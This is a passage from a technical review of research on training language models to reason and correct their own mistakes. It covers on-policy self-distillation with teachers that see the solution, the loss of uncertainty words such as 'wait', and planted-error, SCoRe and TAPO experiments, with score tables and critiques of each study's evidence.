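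| Added to the prompt | Right answers | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response the model had written with a full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

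With the full solution in view, the model used about a twentieth as many uncertainty words, mostly because it wrote a seventh as much text. The words were also a third as frequent relative to the length of the text.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. The copies trained on responses written without help changed little, but those trained on responses written with the full solution became much worse.

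| Test | Before training | Trained on unguided responses | Trained on solution-guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79 | 51.04 | 20.21 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.92 | 40.00 | 12.71 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06 | 87.66 | 57.03 |
| MATH-500 | 92.19 | 90.93 | 65.52 |

They attribute the damage to lost expressions of uncertainty. However, the solution-guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the others 12,000, so the students may instead have learned to stop too soon. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as the cause in their experiment, but their hindsight-written traces were only about a quarter shorter than the others.

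#### The on-policy runs

In the main experiments, the students wrote the attempts and a privileged teacher graded them. Kim and colleagues used SDPO, which is similar to the method above but measures the gap between teacher and student differently. With a full solution in the teacher's prompt, the DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40 percent and its AMC 2023 score by about 15 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the AIME score from 54.7 to 56.0. Giving the teacher only the final write-up made the drops smaller but didn't eliminate them. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B lost 12.1 percent of its score and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9 percent.

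One AIME problem asks how many ways there are to fill a two-row, three-column grid with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns to 99. The model trained by self-distillation worked out that the top row's digits must add up to 8 and each column's digits to 9. It then counted 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids, leaving out the first condition. It wrote "Let me check" and tested the example grid from the problem, which passed because it meets both conditions. Testing a grid with three zeros in the top row would have exposed the mistake. The model trained by reinforcement learning applied both conditions and found the right answer, 45. This is a single pair of responses, but it shows that a model can check its work and still miss its error.

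Kim and colleagues tested whether losing uncertainty words could itself cause harm by running reinforcement learning with a penalty on the ten words, even in successful attempts. The responses became shorter and the scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. Kim and colleagues call this causal evidence, and it does show that suppressing these words can lower scores. But penalizing "check" and "might" also disrupts ordinary sentences. A comparison run penalizing ten equally common words would show how much of the harm came from this disruption.

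They also found that teacher and student disagreed more than usual at these words. The average KL divergence was 3.8 times the overall mean at one form of "wait" and 6.8 times at one form of "hmm". But both words tend to appear where the model is unsure how to continue, and two probability distributions can differ more at such points.

Uncertainty words aren't always useful. In earlier tests on chemistry questions, self-distillation reduced them and improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues point out that those 2,400 questions fell into only six main types, so the student saw the same types in training and testing. A student that has memorized a method has less need to consider alternatives. When they trained a student on small sets of mathematics problems, scores on the training problems also rose quickly as responses got shorter, but scores on new problems fell.

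### Losses in five reasoning models

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that scores fell for all five reasoning models they trained this way. Each score is an average over three competitions with 30 problems each.

| Model | Before | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
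| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

Short training attempts alone don't explain the losses, although the attempts were at most 4,096 tokens long and the test allowed about 39,000. When a larger model, Qwen3-8B, graded equally short attempts by Qwen3-1.7B without seeing a solution, the student improved from 37.2 to 39.2. Giving the larger teacher the solution made the student fall to 35.0 instead.

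The damage also grew with the amount of information the teacher had. A teacher that saw only the final answer kept students close to their original performance. A teacher that saw a full solution helped them most when tests cut responses off at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and hurt them most when responses could run past 32,000. These students had learned to finish sooner, which helps when the limit is tight but leaves tokens unused when it is not.

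#### When the teacher marks "wait" down

Kaur and colleagues scored the same student attempts with two versions of the larger teacher, one with the solution and one without. In one attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The teacher without the solution supported these tokens, while the teacher with the solution gave them log-ratios, $\log q - \log p$, of −1.96 and −4.97. It assigned "But" a probability about 7 times lower than the student did, and "wait" a probability about 144 times lower, even though reconsidering might have corrected the attempt. In another attempt, which reached the right answer, the log-ratio for a "but" was −12.70.

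These few passages were selected from attempts graded by a larger model, not by a copy of the student. They show that a teacher with the solution can discourage reconsideration in a failing attempt, but not how often it does. After training with the teacher that had the solution, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.85 before. When the same teacher didn't have the solution, the rate after training was 3.79.

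Across the five self-distilled models, however, words that signal backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. Words that signal verification fell further, from 1.63 to 1.35. A 2 percent drop in backtracking words seems too small to explain much of the lost accuracy, unless the missing words were unusually important. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that suppressing these words caused the losses.

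### Gains that don't need the solution

Other experiments with the same method have produced gains, mostly because the teacher and student ran in different modes. Qwen3 models can write a long reasoning trace before answering (thinking mode) or skip it (direct mode). If the student writes in direct mode and the teacher, a copy of the student, grades in thinking mode, their probabilities differ even when neither has the solution. The student can then learn from the teacher's thinking mode alone.

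Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, used this arrangement to measure how much the solution contributes. They compared a teacher given no help with teachers given six kinds of help for each problem, ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points when the teacher had no help, 2.4 when it had the answer, 3.1 with a polished solution and 2.4 with a full trace. Giving the teacher another problem's answer still produced a gain of 1.7 points. Training without help therefore achieved more than half the gain of training with each kind of help. In a second model family, SmolLM3, a full trace added 2 points over no help at step 50, so solutions can sometimes contribute more.

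When Zhang and colleagues instead had the students write long attempts in thinking mode, performance fell in both model families rather than improving. But the teachers in Qwen penalized reflection markers such as "wait" in both setups, so suppressing those markers can't alone explain why one setup helped and the other hurt.

They also tried protecting these words by removing or reducing the loss wherever the student had written one. The students' use of them changed by about 1 percent at most, and accuracy didn't improve. They ran this test only in the direct-mode arrangement, where students were already improving, so we can't tell from it whether protection would help in thinking mode. Removing the loss at "wait" also doesn't stop the teacher from influencing the words around it, including those that would lead up to a doubt.

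Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that giving the teacher the solution could even hinder training. Their students also wrote in direct mode while teachers graded in thinking mode. After 100 steps, average scores on five competitions, again in direct mode, were as follows.

| Student | Before | Teacher with the solution | Teacher with only the problem |
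|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1 | 28.7 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4 | 36.1 | 44.7 |

The two larger students could already score about 60 percent in thinking mode. Qiu and Agarwal call the pattern "reasoning arbitrage" because the training brings some of a model's thinking-mode ability into its direct mode. A developer who saw only Qwen3-8B's rise from 18.4 to 36.1 might credit the solutions, even though the model would have done better without them.

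#### Moving away from the teacher

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, kept teacher and student in direct mode and found that students improved when moving away from the teacher. They also showed that a common form of the loss can accidentally cause this movement. Developers often cap each token's term, $q\log(q/p)$, to keep a few tokens from dominating training. Once a term exceeds the cap, it no longer changes with the student, so it stops making that token more likely.

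In the correct shop attempt, suppose "so" is the only alternative to "wait". The student gives "so" 80 percent and the teacher gives it 98, which makes its term about 0.20. That is well above the caps these studies used, which ranged from 0.0000001 to 0.05. The only term that still affects the student is the one for "wait",

$$0.02\,\log\frac{0.02}{p(\text{wait})},$$

and it gets smaller as $p(\text{wait})$ grows. Minimizing the loss therefore makes "wait" more common, even though the teacher considers it unlikely. He and colleagues derive the general target for such a token as $q + Q_C\,p$, where $Q_C$ is the teacher's total probability for the capped tokens. Here, that is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.20$, or 21.6 percent, slightly above the student's original 20.

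Without a cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved towards its teacher. Its outputs got shorter, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8 to about 9.4 percent. Qwen3-8B had a very low cap and moved away from its teacher. Its accuracy rose from 26.3 to 49.6 percent, and its outputs more than doubled in length.

He and colleagues then reversed the training on purpose, using a target proportional to $p^2/q$. In the shop example, this target gives "wait" a probability of 75 percent. The best scores from reversed training were 41.0, 67.1 and 73.8 percent for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all far above their original direct-mode scores. When the teacher had a solution to a completely different problem, the scores still reached 40.0, 60.4 and 71.5 percent.

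A solution to another problem can't show where the student went wrong, so the gains didn't depend on the teacher locating errors. Qiu and Agarwal measured the untrained models in thinking mode at 47.8, 73.3 and 75.0 percent on the same test. Reversed training therefore seems to have brought students close to what they could already do in that mode. This comparison is approximate because the two groups used different sampling settings.

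With the strongest reversal, responses grew until every one hit the 32,000-token limit, and accuracy fell to zero by step 60. He and colleagues used one training seed throughout, so the exact peaks might differ with other seeds, but the change in length was very large in all three models. They describe privileged teachers as "thinking switches", which fits their experiments because the main effect was on how much the student wrote. A better use of the solution might still teach something specific.

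### Repairing an error without noticing it

To teach a student when to reconsider, the teacher has to respond differently to right and wrong steps. Qiu and Agarwal tested whether Qwen3 teachers running in thinking mode could do this when shown the solution.

They collected the models' own failed attempts and had two judge models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, mark the earliest passage containing a mathematical error. They kept 50 attempts for each model size, cut each off after the error, and let the teacher continue from there four times. A continuation counted as a recovery if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution.

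| Teacher's information | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Problem and another problem's solution | 41.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Problem and its solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

The right solution raised recovery by 22.5 to 26 points. An irrelevant one lowered it, so the extra text alone didn't help. The solution's content mattered a great deal, unlike in He and colleagues' experiments.

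However, a teacher can recover from an error without identifying it. A teacher continuing the shop attempt from 73.33 could write "Set the original price to P. Then 0.88P = 66, so P = 75." This abandons the mistake without comparing 73.33 with anything.

Qiu and Agarwal tested this directly by asking the teacher whether partial attempts contained a visible error, using 200 pairs for each model size. Each pair came from one attempt, with one version ending before the error and the other after it. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher flagged only 13.0 to 25.5 percent of the versions that contained an error. The two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it.

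The teacher judged both members of a pair correctly in 6.5 to 13.0 percent of cases. Even the model that flagged the most errors failed to judge the sound part of the same attempt correctly about half the times it flagged one. Seeing the solution raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy by 5.75 points, but accepting every partial attempt would still have scored higher.

Depending on the model and condition, between 3 and 21 percent of responses had no verdict in the required format, and Qiu and Agarwal counted these as wrong. That could lower the flag rate noticeably, but correcting for it couldn't raise a rate of 25 percent to reliable detection. The teacher also had instructions not to solve the whole problem, which may have discouraged the work needed to find a subtle error.

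#### Does the error show up in the token scores?

The student learns from the teacher's token probabilities, not from these verdicts, and the probabilities might reflect an error that the teacher doesn't report. Qiu and Agarwal looked for such a signal in two ways.

They first asked whether teacher and student disagreed more on wrong attempts than on right ones. They estimated the chance that a randomly chosen wrong attempt showed more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one. A signal that couldn't tell them apart would give 50 percent, and most of the results were close to that. However, they averaged the disagreement over 512 tokens, which could hide a strong response to one bad step.

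The second, more local test began just before a known error, where the student wrote four possible continuations of 128 tokens each. The researchers selected one using either the student's own probabilities or the difference between the teacher's and the student's. Including the teacher's probabilities raised the eventual success rate by 5.7 points for the smallest model. The changes for the two larger models were +0.7 and −1.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

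Neither test measures the teacher's probability for "wait". A more direct test would compare that probability just before and just after a marked error. If it rises only after the error, the teacher is teaching when to check, even if it can't explain what went wrong. The results so far make a strong signal unlikely in the larger models but don't exclude a weak one.

#### Training on verified corrections

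Qiu and Agarwal then tried training the students on better corrections. GPT-5.6-Sol found an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for fixing it. A teacher shown the solution and this instruction continued the attempt, and the researchers kept the corrections that were right and understandable on their own. In three versions of the training, these corrections replaced 25, 50 or 100 percent of the self-distillation updates.

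The more corrections the students trained on, the better they predicted corrections on new questions. But when they had to continue from an error themselves, all three versions did worse than ordinary self-distillation. Training only on corrections also lowered scores on the five competitions, by 7.25 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.42 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

In this experiment, students learned what a correction looks like but didn't get better at making one. However, the experiment was small, with 25 test questions for one model and 20 for the other. The untrained models already answered 86 to 92 percent of them correctly, which left little room to improve. The result is a reason to doubt that predicting corrections is enough, but it is weak evidence that this kind of training can't work.

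Solutions did help in one of the group's experiments, which used a variant called Purified OPSD. This variant reduces the influence of preferences that come from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the model's predictions without it. Teacher and student both ran in thinking mode, so without a solution their probabilities would have been identical and the student would have had nothing to learn. The students gained 0.7 to 1.9 points after 100 steps, while ordinary self-distillation lowered their scores by 1.9 to 3.6. Seeing the solution therefore gave the teacher something useful to teach, though the scores don't show whether that involved checking.

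### An answer, a solution and an order to reach it

Seeing the answer, seeing a full solution and being told to reach the answer each change the writer's task differently. The harm from full solutions therefore need not conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that students scored only about a point lower when the writer could see the answer but wasn't told to reach it.

Knowing the answer removes little of the search unless the writer uses it as a starting point. For example, someone who knows that the original price was 75 dollars still has to find the factor 0.88. Several self-distillation results fit this. Kaur and colleagues' students stayed close to their original performance when the teacher had only the answer. In He and colleagues' measurements, a full solution cut the probability of "wait" to about 35 percent of its usual value on average, while a bare answer left it at 71 to 77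 percent.

Their answer-only results also hint at useful feedback. The teacher became less likely to end the response when the answer in its prompt differed from the student's, and slightly more likely to end it when the two matched. A student could learn from this to keep working after a wrong result. But the teacher didn't make "wait" more likely in either case, and He and colleagues didn't show that training a student towards such a teacher improves checking.

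A writer given a full solution stops searching for one, even when not asked to justify an answer. Kim and colleagues told the model only to solve the original question correctly, but with the full solution in view, its uncertainty words fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. With the same instruction and the final write-up instead, which was about 640 tokens long, the count was 159.8. The write-up presumably stated the answer too, so the large drop came mainly from having the detailed reasoning to follow.

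Robert and Qader nevertheless rank the bare answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, because the student can't reconstruct where it came from. They acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this ranking. In these self-distillation experiments, showing the full solution usually did more harm than showing the bare answer. The order could be different when the teacher is a separate, stronger model, as in one of the comparisons they rely on.

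Telling the writer to reach a given answer can do harm even when there is no solution to copy, because the writer can start from the answer, 75, and look for reasons to support it. Changing the instruction removed most of the harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but this helped much less when the writer had a full solution. When Kim and colleagues told the model to solve the problem from scratch and express as much uncertainty as possible, it used 31.4 uncertainty words per response instead of 8.8. Students trained with that prompt scored slightly better than before, but still well below the original model.

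In self-distillation the teacher only grades, so an instruction can affect the student only by changing the teacher's probabilities. Qiu and Agarwal's teacher prompt combined a full solution with a request to derive "the same final answer" and an invitation to backtrack. Their experiments don't separate the effect of that request from the effect of the solution. Testing the same request while showing the teacher only the answer would show whether the request does as much harm when a model grades attempts as when it writes the reasoning itself.

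## Can a model learn to catch its own mistakes from mistakes planted for it?

Someone who plants an error in a correct trace knows where it is and can put the correction directly after it, whereas a teacher shown the solution often can't tell which step of an attempt is wrong. Qiu and Agarwal's student models learned to predict corrections without getting better at making them, but they had few examples. Planted errors are easy to produce and exactly labelled, so a model trained to imitate traces that contain and correct them has a better chance of learning to detect mistakes.

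*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of planting errors from self-driving cars. A car that had learned only from good driving drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because it had no examples of recovering. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the car to steer back.

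### Planted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues trained three small models, from the Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Every puzzle could be solved by repeatedly filling in a cell that had only one possible number left.

They fine-tuned two versions of each model for each task. The control version learned from correct traces only, while the other learned from a set in which a fifth of the traces had one to four errors planted in random places. In one example, the correct line adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The altered trace gets 106,252, continues with "Ah! I made a mistake", and then gives the correct line. They left the wrong line out of the loss, so the model didn't learn to write it but could still read it while learning to predict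 the next two lines.

To make the errors realistic, the group first studied the mistakes fine-tuned models made. In the multiplication traces, half of the errors planted in additions were wrong carries, and the rest were wrong digits or small offsets. In Sudoku, half were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had several candidates.

For the test, they cut traces off just after the first error and let the student continue. An error counted as recognized if the next line was "Ah! I made a mistake", and as corrected if the line after that was also right. They compared planted errors with real ones from the control model.

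On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 student recognized 94 percent of the planted errors but only 8 percent of the real ones. On multiplication, the gemma-3 student recognized 83 percent of the planted errors and 20 percent of the real ones. Qwen2.5 on multiplication was the exception. It recognized all of the planted errors and 78 percent of the real ones, but the share it corrected fell from 99 to 40 percent.

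Final accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points for every model. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 gained roughly 10 points and gemma-3 gained nothing. Self-correction probably can't explain all of Qwen2.5's gain. The model recognizes 8 percent of its first errors, so unless it often catches errors later, self-correction can rescue at most about 8 percent of the puzzles it would otherwise fail. Training on invalid moves labelled as mistakes may have taught it to avoid them.

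Wu and colleagues did not count false alarms. A general tendency to write "Ah! I made a mistake" can't explain a fall from 94 to 8 percent, because the same student faced both kinds of error, but it could explain some of Qwen2.5's 78 percent on multiplication. A student that flags every difficult-looking addition would catch many real errors even if it couldn't tell right additions from wrong ones.

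### Why covering the real errors was not enough

The group tested whether planting the wrong kind of errors could explain the result. They took 100 multiplication traces with real errors from each control model, cut each trace off just before the error, and had their error generator propose 10,000 wrong lines for that position. At least one proposal matched the real error exactly in 95.3 percent of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0 percent for Llama-3.2 and 99.0 percent for gemma-3. In 70 percent of the Qwen2.5 traces, the generator gave the exact real error a probability above 15 percent.

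The reported check covers only multiplication, so it can't rule out a mismatch in Sudoku, where Qwen2.5's recognition collapsed. The gemma-3 result on multiplication is better evidence that coverage isn't enough.

The check shows that the generator could have produced a given error at a given step, but the student may not have seen it there. Training included about 100,000 wrong steps, but they fell in random places in random problems, and many were probably steps the student could do correctly.

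This matters if the student finds errors by comparison. Let $c$ be the text so far, $s$ the line that follows it, and $g(c)$ the line the student would have written itself. A student could catch most planted errors with the rule

$$\text{announce a mistake if } s \neq g(c).$$

In the example, the student's own addition gives 96,252, which doesn't match the planted 106,252. But if the student makes the carry error itself, $g(c)$ is also 106,252 and the two numbers match. The planted error was detectable because the student's own calculation was correct, which it isn't when the student makes the error itself. Adding more wrong lines to the training data wouldn't help, even if they included every mistake the student ever makes.

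Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though they do describe the real errors as dependent on context. The explanation fits the low recognition rates for gemma-3 on multiplication and Qwen2.5 on Sudoku. The rate for Qwen2.5 on multiplication may be higher partly because the real errors came from the control model. That model got 92 percent of those problems right, and the student may have been able to do some of the additions that the control got wrong.

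But that can't be the full explanation, because the student announced a mistake in 78 percent of cases and corrected only 40 percent. It repeated the original error in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct. Wu and colleagues suggest that the student may have learned separate mechanisms for calculating and checking, without learning to use the check to change the calculation. Sampling at a higher temperature didn't close the gap, and neither did giving the recognition and correction lines more weight in training.

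They also tried prompting language models to plant more realistic errors, which is how some hindsight-written traces get their mistakes. The models often acknowledged a mistake while making it, or made implausible mistakes. A student model can learn to spot such errors without checking the reasoning.

Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain why on-policy reinforcement learning teaches self-correction so well. However, they didn't train any models that way, so their experiments don't show that it would have succeeded on the tasks where planted errors failed.

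### When planted errors helped

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already found large benefits. They used a program to generate problems in which quantities depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each of a school's film studios. They kept the arithmetic easy, so the usual mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the quantities it depends on. They planted false starts of this kind, each followed immediately by a correction, and trained models from scratch on the result.

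According to the group's slides for *Physics of Language Models*, accuracy rose from 78 percent with error-free training data to 94 percent with planted errors. The number of training tokens was the same, so the models given errors trained on fewer problems. More errors generally helped, even when about half of the solution steps had one.

The models rarely made the errors, even though the errors stayed in the loss. This is surprising, since training on a wrong step makes it more probable. The likely reason is that the false starts were spread randomly over many quantities, so no single wrong choice became more probable than a right one. A writer staging errors would repeatedly choose a tempting mistake, such as 73.33 in the shop problem, so training could make that mistake more probable than the right step.

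Even crude errors worked. When the group inserted a random step from later in the solution and then "corrected" it to the proper one, accuracy reached 91 percent. Some of the inserted steps weren't errors, since two steps can sometimes come in either order.

These scores measure final answers, so they don't separate errors the model caught from errors it learned to avoid. But Ye and colleagues measured error recognition in a model trained only on correct solutions. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to test whether this activity indicated that a quantity was ready to calculate. The probe was right 99 percent of the time across all quantities, but when the model had just made a real mistake, the probe detected it only about 60 percent of the time.

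That drop is similar to the one Wu and colleagues found, but smaller. A model's mistakes are concentrated where its judgement is poor, so a detector that works almost everywhere can still fail on them. Ye and colleagues instead emphasize that the model often detects its mistake. They suggest that the model has to consider all the quantities at once before naming one, but afterwards it can focus on that one and detect that something is missing. Writing the first half of a wrong step therefore makes the mistake easier to detect. Writing out a wrong sum helps less, because checking it mostly means redoing the addition.

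Sudoku moves are also easy to check, yet Qwen2.5 didn't learn to recognize real errors from planted ones. The amount and stage of training may explain the difference. Ye and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, to fine-tune models already trained on error-free data. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, however much correction data they used. Fine-tuning all the parameters did improve accuracy, given enough data, but they say this was close to continuing the original training. They concluded that developers should include corrections from the start of training.

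### Learning from an earlier version's mistakes

Real mistakes avoid the problem of unrealistic errors, but a stored collection of them goes out of date as the student model changes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, collected pairs of attempts at competition mathematics problems from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Between attempts, they told the model that "there might be an error in the solution above" and asked for a correction, using the same message whether or not the first attempt was right.

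They tried two ways of turning the attempts into training data: keeping only the revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and pairing wrong attempts with right ones written separately. They also tried adding pairs in which both attempts were right. The last two columns of the table show their results converted into shares of the answers that were wrong or right at first.

| Training data | Right at first | Right after revision | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
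|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful revisions and right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Spliced pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Spliced and right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the successful revisions, every first attempt was wrong. A student trained on them changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, perhaps because it had learned to change its answer without checking. Adding pairs in which both attempts were right reduced these errors, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the student corrected. When these pairs were added to spliced pairs, the student's revisions never turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. These students seem to have become less likely to revise without getting much better at recognizing when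 they should.

Kumar and colleagues then tracked one student model during training. It got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model, but worse at correcting its own current first attempts. Kumar said in VentureBeat's *DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge* that such a model might learn to fix the original model's mistakes but "might not have enough capabilities to detect its own mistakes".

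SCoRe instead uses on-policy reinforcement learning, so the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. Rewarding only correct answers could still teach it to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. SCoRe therefore starts by rewarding correct second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. It then trains the model on both attempts, with a bonus when the second improves on the first.

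This raised the net effect of revision by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. The original model had been losing 15.8 points by changing right answers to wrong ones, so a student that only stopped doing this would have improved about as much. Leaving right answers alone is a useful part of error recognition, and this is a fair test of it because the message never changes. But the message also prompts the student to look for an error, so the scores don't show whether it would look unprompted. They also don't show whether it could say what was wrong.

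### What "wait" adds

The self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured suggests, more hopefully, that models may already be able to correct many of their errors but don't habitually try. If so, training on corrections only needs to teach them to try.

The average blind spot of 64.5 percent is a relative drop in accuracy, not the share of errors that models missed. For example, a model would have a blind spot of this size if it succeeded 80 percent of the time when an error came from the user and 28.4 percent of the time when the same error appeared in its own text.

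To test whether training causes the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces from a dataset that includes many corrections. The blind spot shrank by an average of 76 percent across three sets of test problems, which range from trivial questions to competition mathematics, even though more than 98 percent of the traces weren't about mathematics. On grade-school word problems, it fell from 97.1 to 34.7 percent. Tsui used LoRA, which had failed for Ye and colleagues. But before fine-tuning, Llama had already trained on a huge range of text that probably included people correcting one another, while Ye and colleagues' models had trained on no corrections. A small amount of fine-tuning may only be able to activate an ability that a model already has.

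Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error also removed most of the gap, without any training. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, rose from 56.7 to 90.2 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, scored 90.8 percent. This suggests that much of R1's advantage on these problems comes from starting to reconsider rather than from being better at fixing errors.

But in this experiment, Tsui always placed the word right after a known mistake, so the model only had to find and repair the mistake, not recognize that there was one. As in the fine-tuning experiment, Tsui scored the final answers that followed planted errors. Neither result shows that a model can tell its own right steps from its wrong ones, and the low catch rates in Tsui's test on real errors give reason to doubt that it can.

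#### A theory that doesn't explain the gap

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical account. Let $J_t$ describe how a small change in the model's internal state at step $t-1$ affects its state at step $t$. Over $T$ steps, the effects multiply:

$$F_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} J_t.$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ is the absolute value of the largest eigenvalue of $F_T$. Repeatedly applying $F_T$ makes a small disturbance fade if $\rho$ is below 1, but not if it is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, because its errors then persist and distort its later judgement. They also claim that a word such as "wait" triggers correction exactly when

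$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where $\kappa$ is the relative size of the change that the word causes in the model's state.

The two claims conflict. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should trigger correction. When $\rho$ is below 1, there is no blind spot to remove. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous for $\rho \geq 1$, but they still use it to explain Tsui's result with "Wait". For that explanation they set $\rho$ at 0.95, although they report values of 1.08 to 1.42 for text models that have the blind spot.

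The theory also treats a model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state and the user's error as text. In Tsui's experiment, however, both errors were text and differed only in whether they were labeled as the model's or the user's.

The reported measurements are also inconclusive. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5 percent for four text models, the same figure Tsui found for 14 models, but their individual results for those four models average only 35.7 percent. The account gives no good reason to think that "wait" works by crossing a threshold.

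### Starting from the student's own errors

If planted errors fail because they aren't the model's own, the natural remedy is to train it to correct mistakes it has just made. In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) had small models reflect on their own wrong answers, then trained them on the reflections that led to a right one. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, Llama 3 8B scored 38.2 percent on its first try. A second try raised its score to 52.4 percent without training or reflection, and to 71.2 percent with both.

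The models didn't have to recognize their errors, though. In both training and testing, their answers were checked against the answer key, and they revised only the wrong ones. The study shows that training can improve repair, at least on some tasks. But on programming problems, a model given the same kind of training scored 29.6 percent after its second try, compared with 44.0 percent for the untrained model.

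#### Real mistakes with hindsight-written corrections

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, combine the student's real errors with corrections written in hindsight. Their method, TAPO, adds these steps to reinforcement learning:

1. The student attempts each problem eight times.
2. If at least two attempts are right and at least four are wrong, the program pairs up to four wrong attempts with right ones.
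3. The student sees both attempts in a pair and has to find the first critical mistake in the wrong one.
4. It copies the wrong attempt up to and including the mistake, adds a phrase of reconsideration, and continues to the answer.
5. The program checks the answer and rewards successful corrections, comparing them only with other corrections of the same problem.

The group calls the results "micro-reflective" traces. The error is real, but the student locates it while being shown a correct solution, so the "wait" still depends on information the student won't have when it is deployed. TAPO also gives less weight to words to which the student assigns low probability. Huang and colleagues note that this reduces the influence of the reflective phrases, so training can emphasize these phrases less than the mathematics that follows them.

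They compared several kinds of training on Qwen3-8B, each for 200 steps from the same starting model. The scores are percentages on three mathematics competitions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7 | 23.8 | 14.4 |
| Imitating the micro-reflective traces | 30.6 | 20.2 | 12.3 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| TAPO | 46.7 | 36.5 | 20.6 |

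Imitation made the student slightly worse, even though the traces contained its own errors. Fine-tuning had already prepared the starting model to write such corrections, so it may have had little left to learn from imitating more. But the result suggests that using the student's real mistakes isn't enough if the student only copies the repairs. TAPO also gives the student examples of failed corrections and trains it to produce them less often.

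After a full run of about 500 steps, TAPO scored 9.6 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 and 2.7 points higher on HMMT, and tied on AIME 2025. Without the preparatory fine-tuning, it scored higher on AIME 2024 but lower on the other two. TAPO also trains on extra traces at every step, so some of its advantage may come from more data.

Besides measuring final accuracy, Huang and colleagues had a larger model judge the corrections. Among responses that attempted a correction, they counted those that located the error, diagnosed it accurately and reached the right answer. TAPO raised this share from 52.0 to 63.4 percent on AIME 2024, from 51.5 to 56.3 percent on AIME 2025 and from 33.8 to 36.8 percent on HMMT. The share excludes errors that the student passed over, so a student that missed nine of its ten errors and repaired the tenth would score 100 percent.

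Much of the improvement seems to have come from the student making fewer mistakes, which is good for users but isn't evidence that it got better at detecting them. On the problems the group judged, the share of right answers that the student reached without any reflection rose from 34.0 to 47.5 percent on AIME 2024 and from 28.0 to 50.4 percent on HMMT.

#### Rewarding the quality of a reflection

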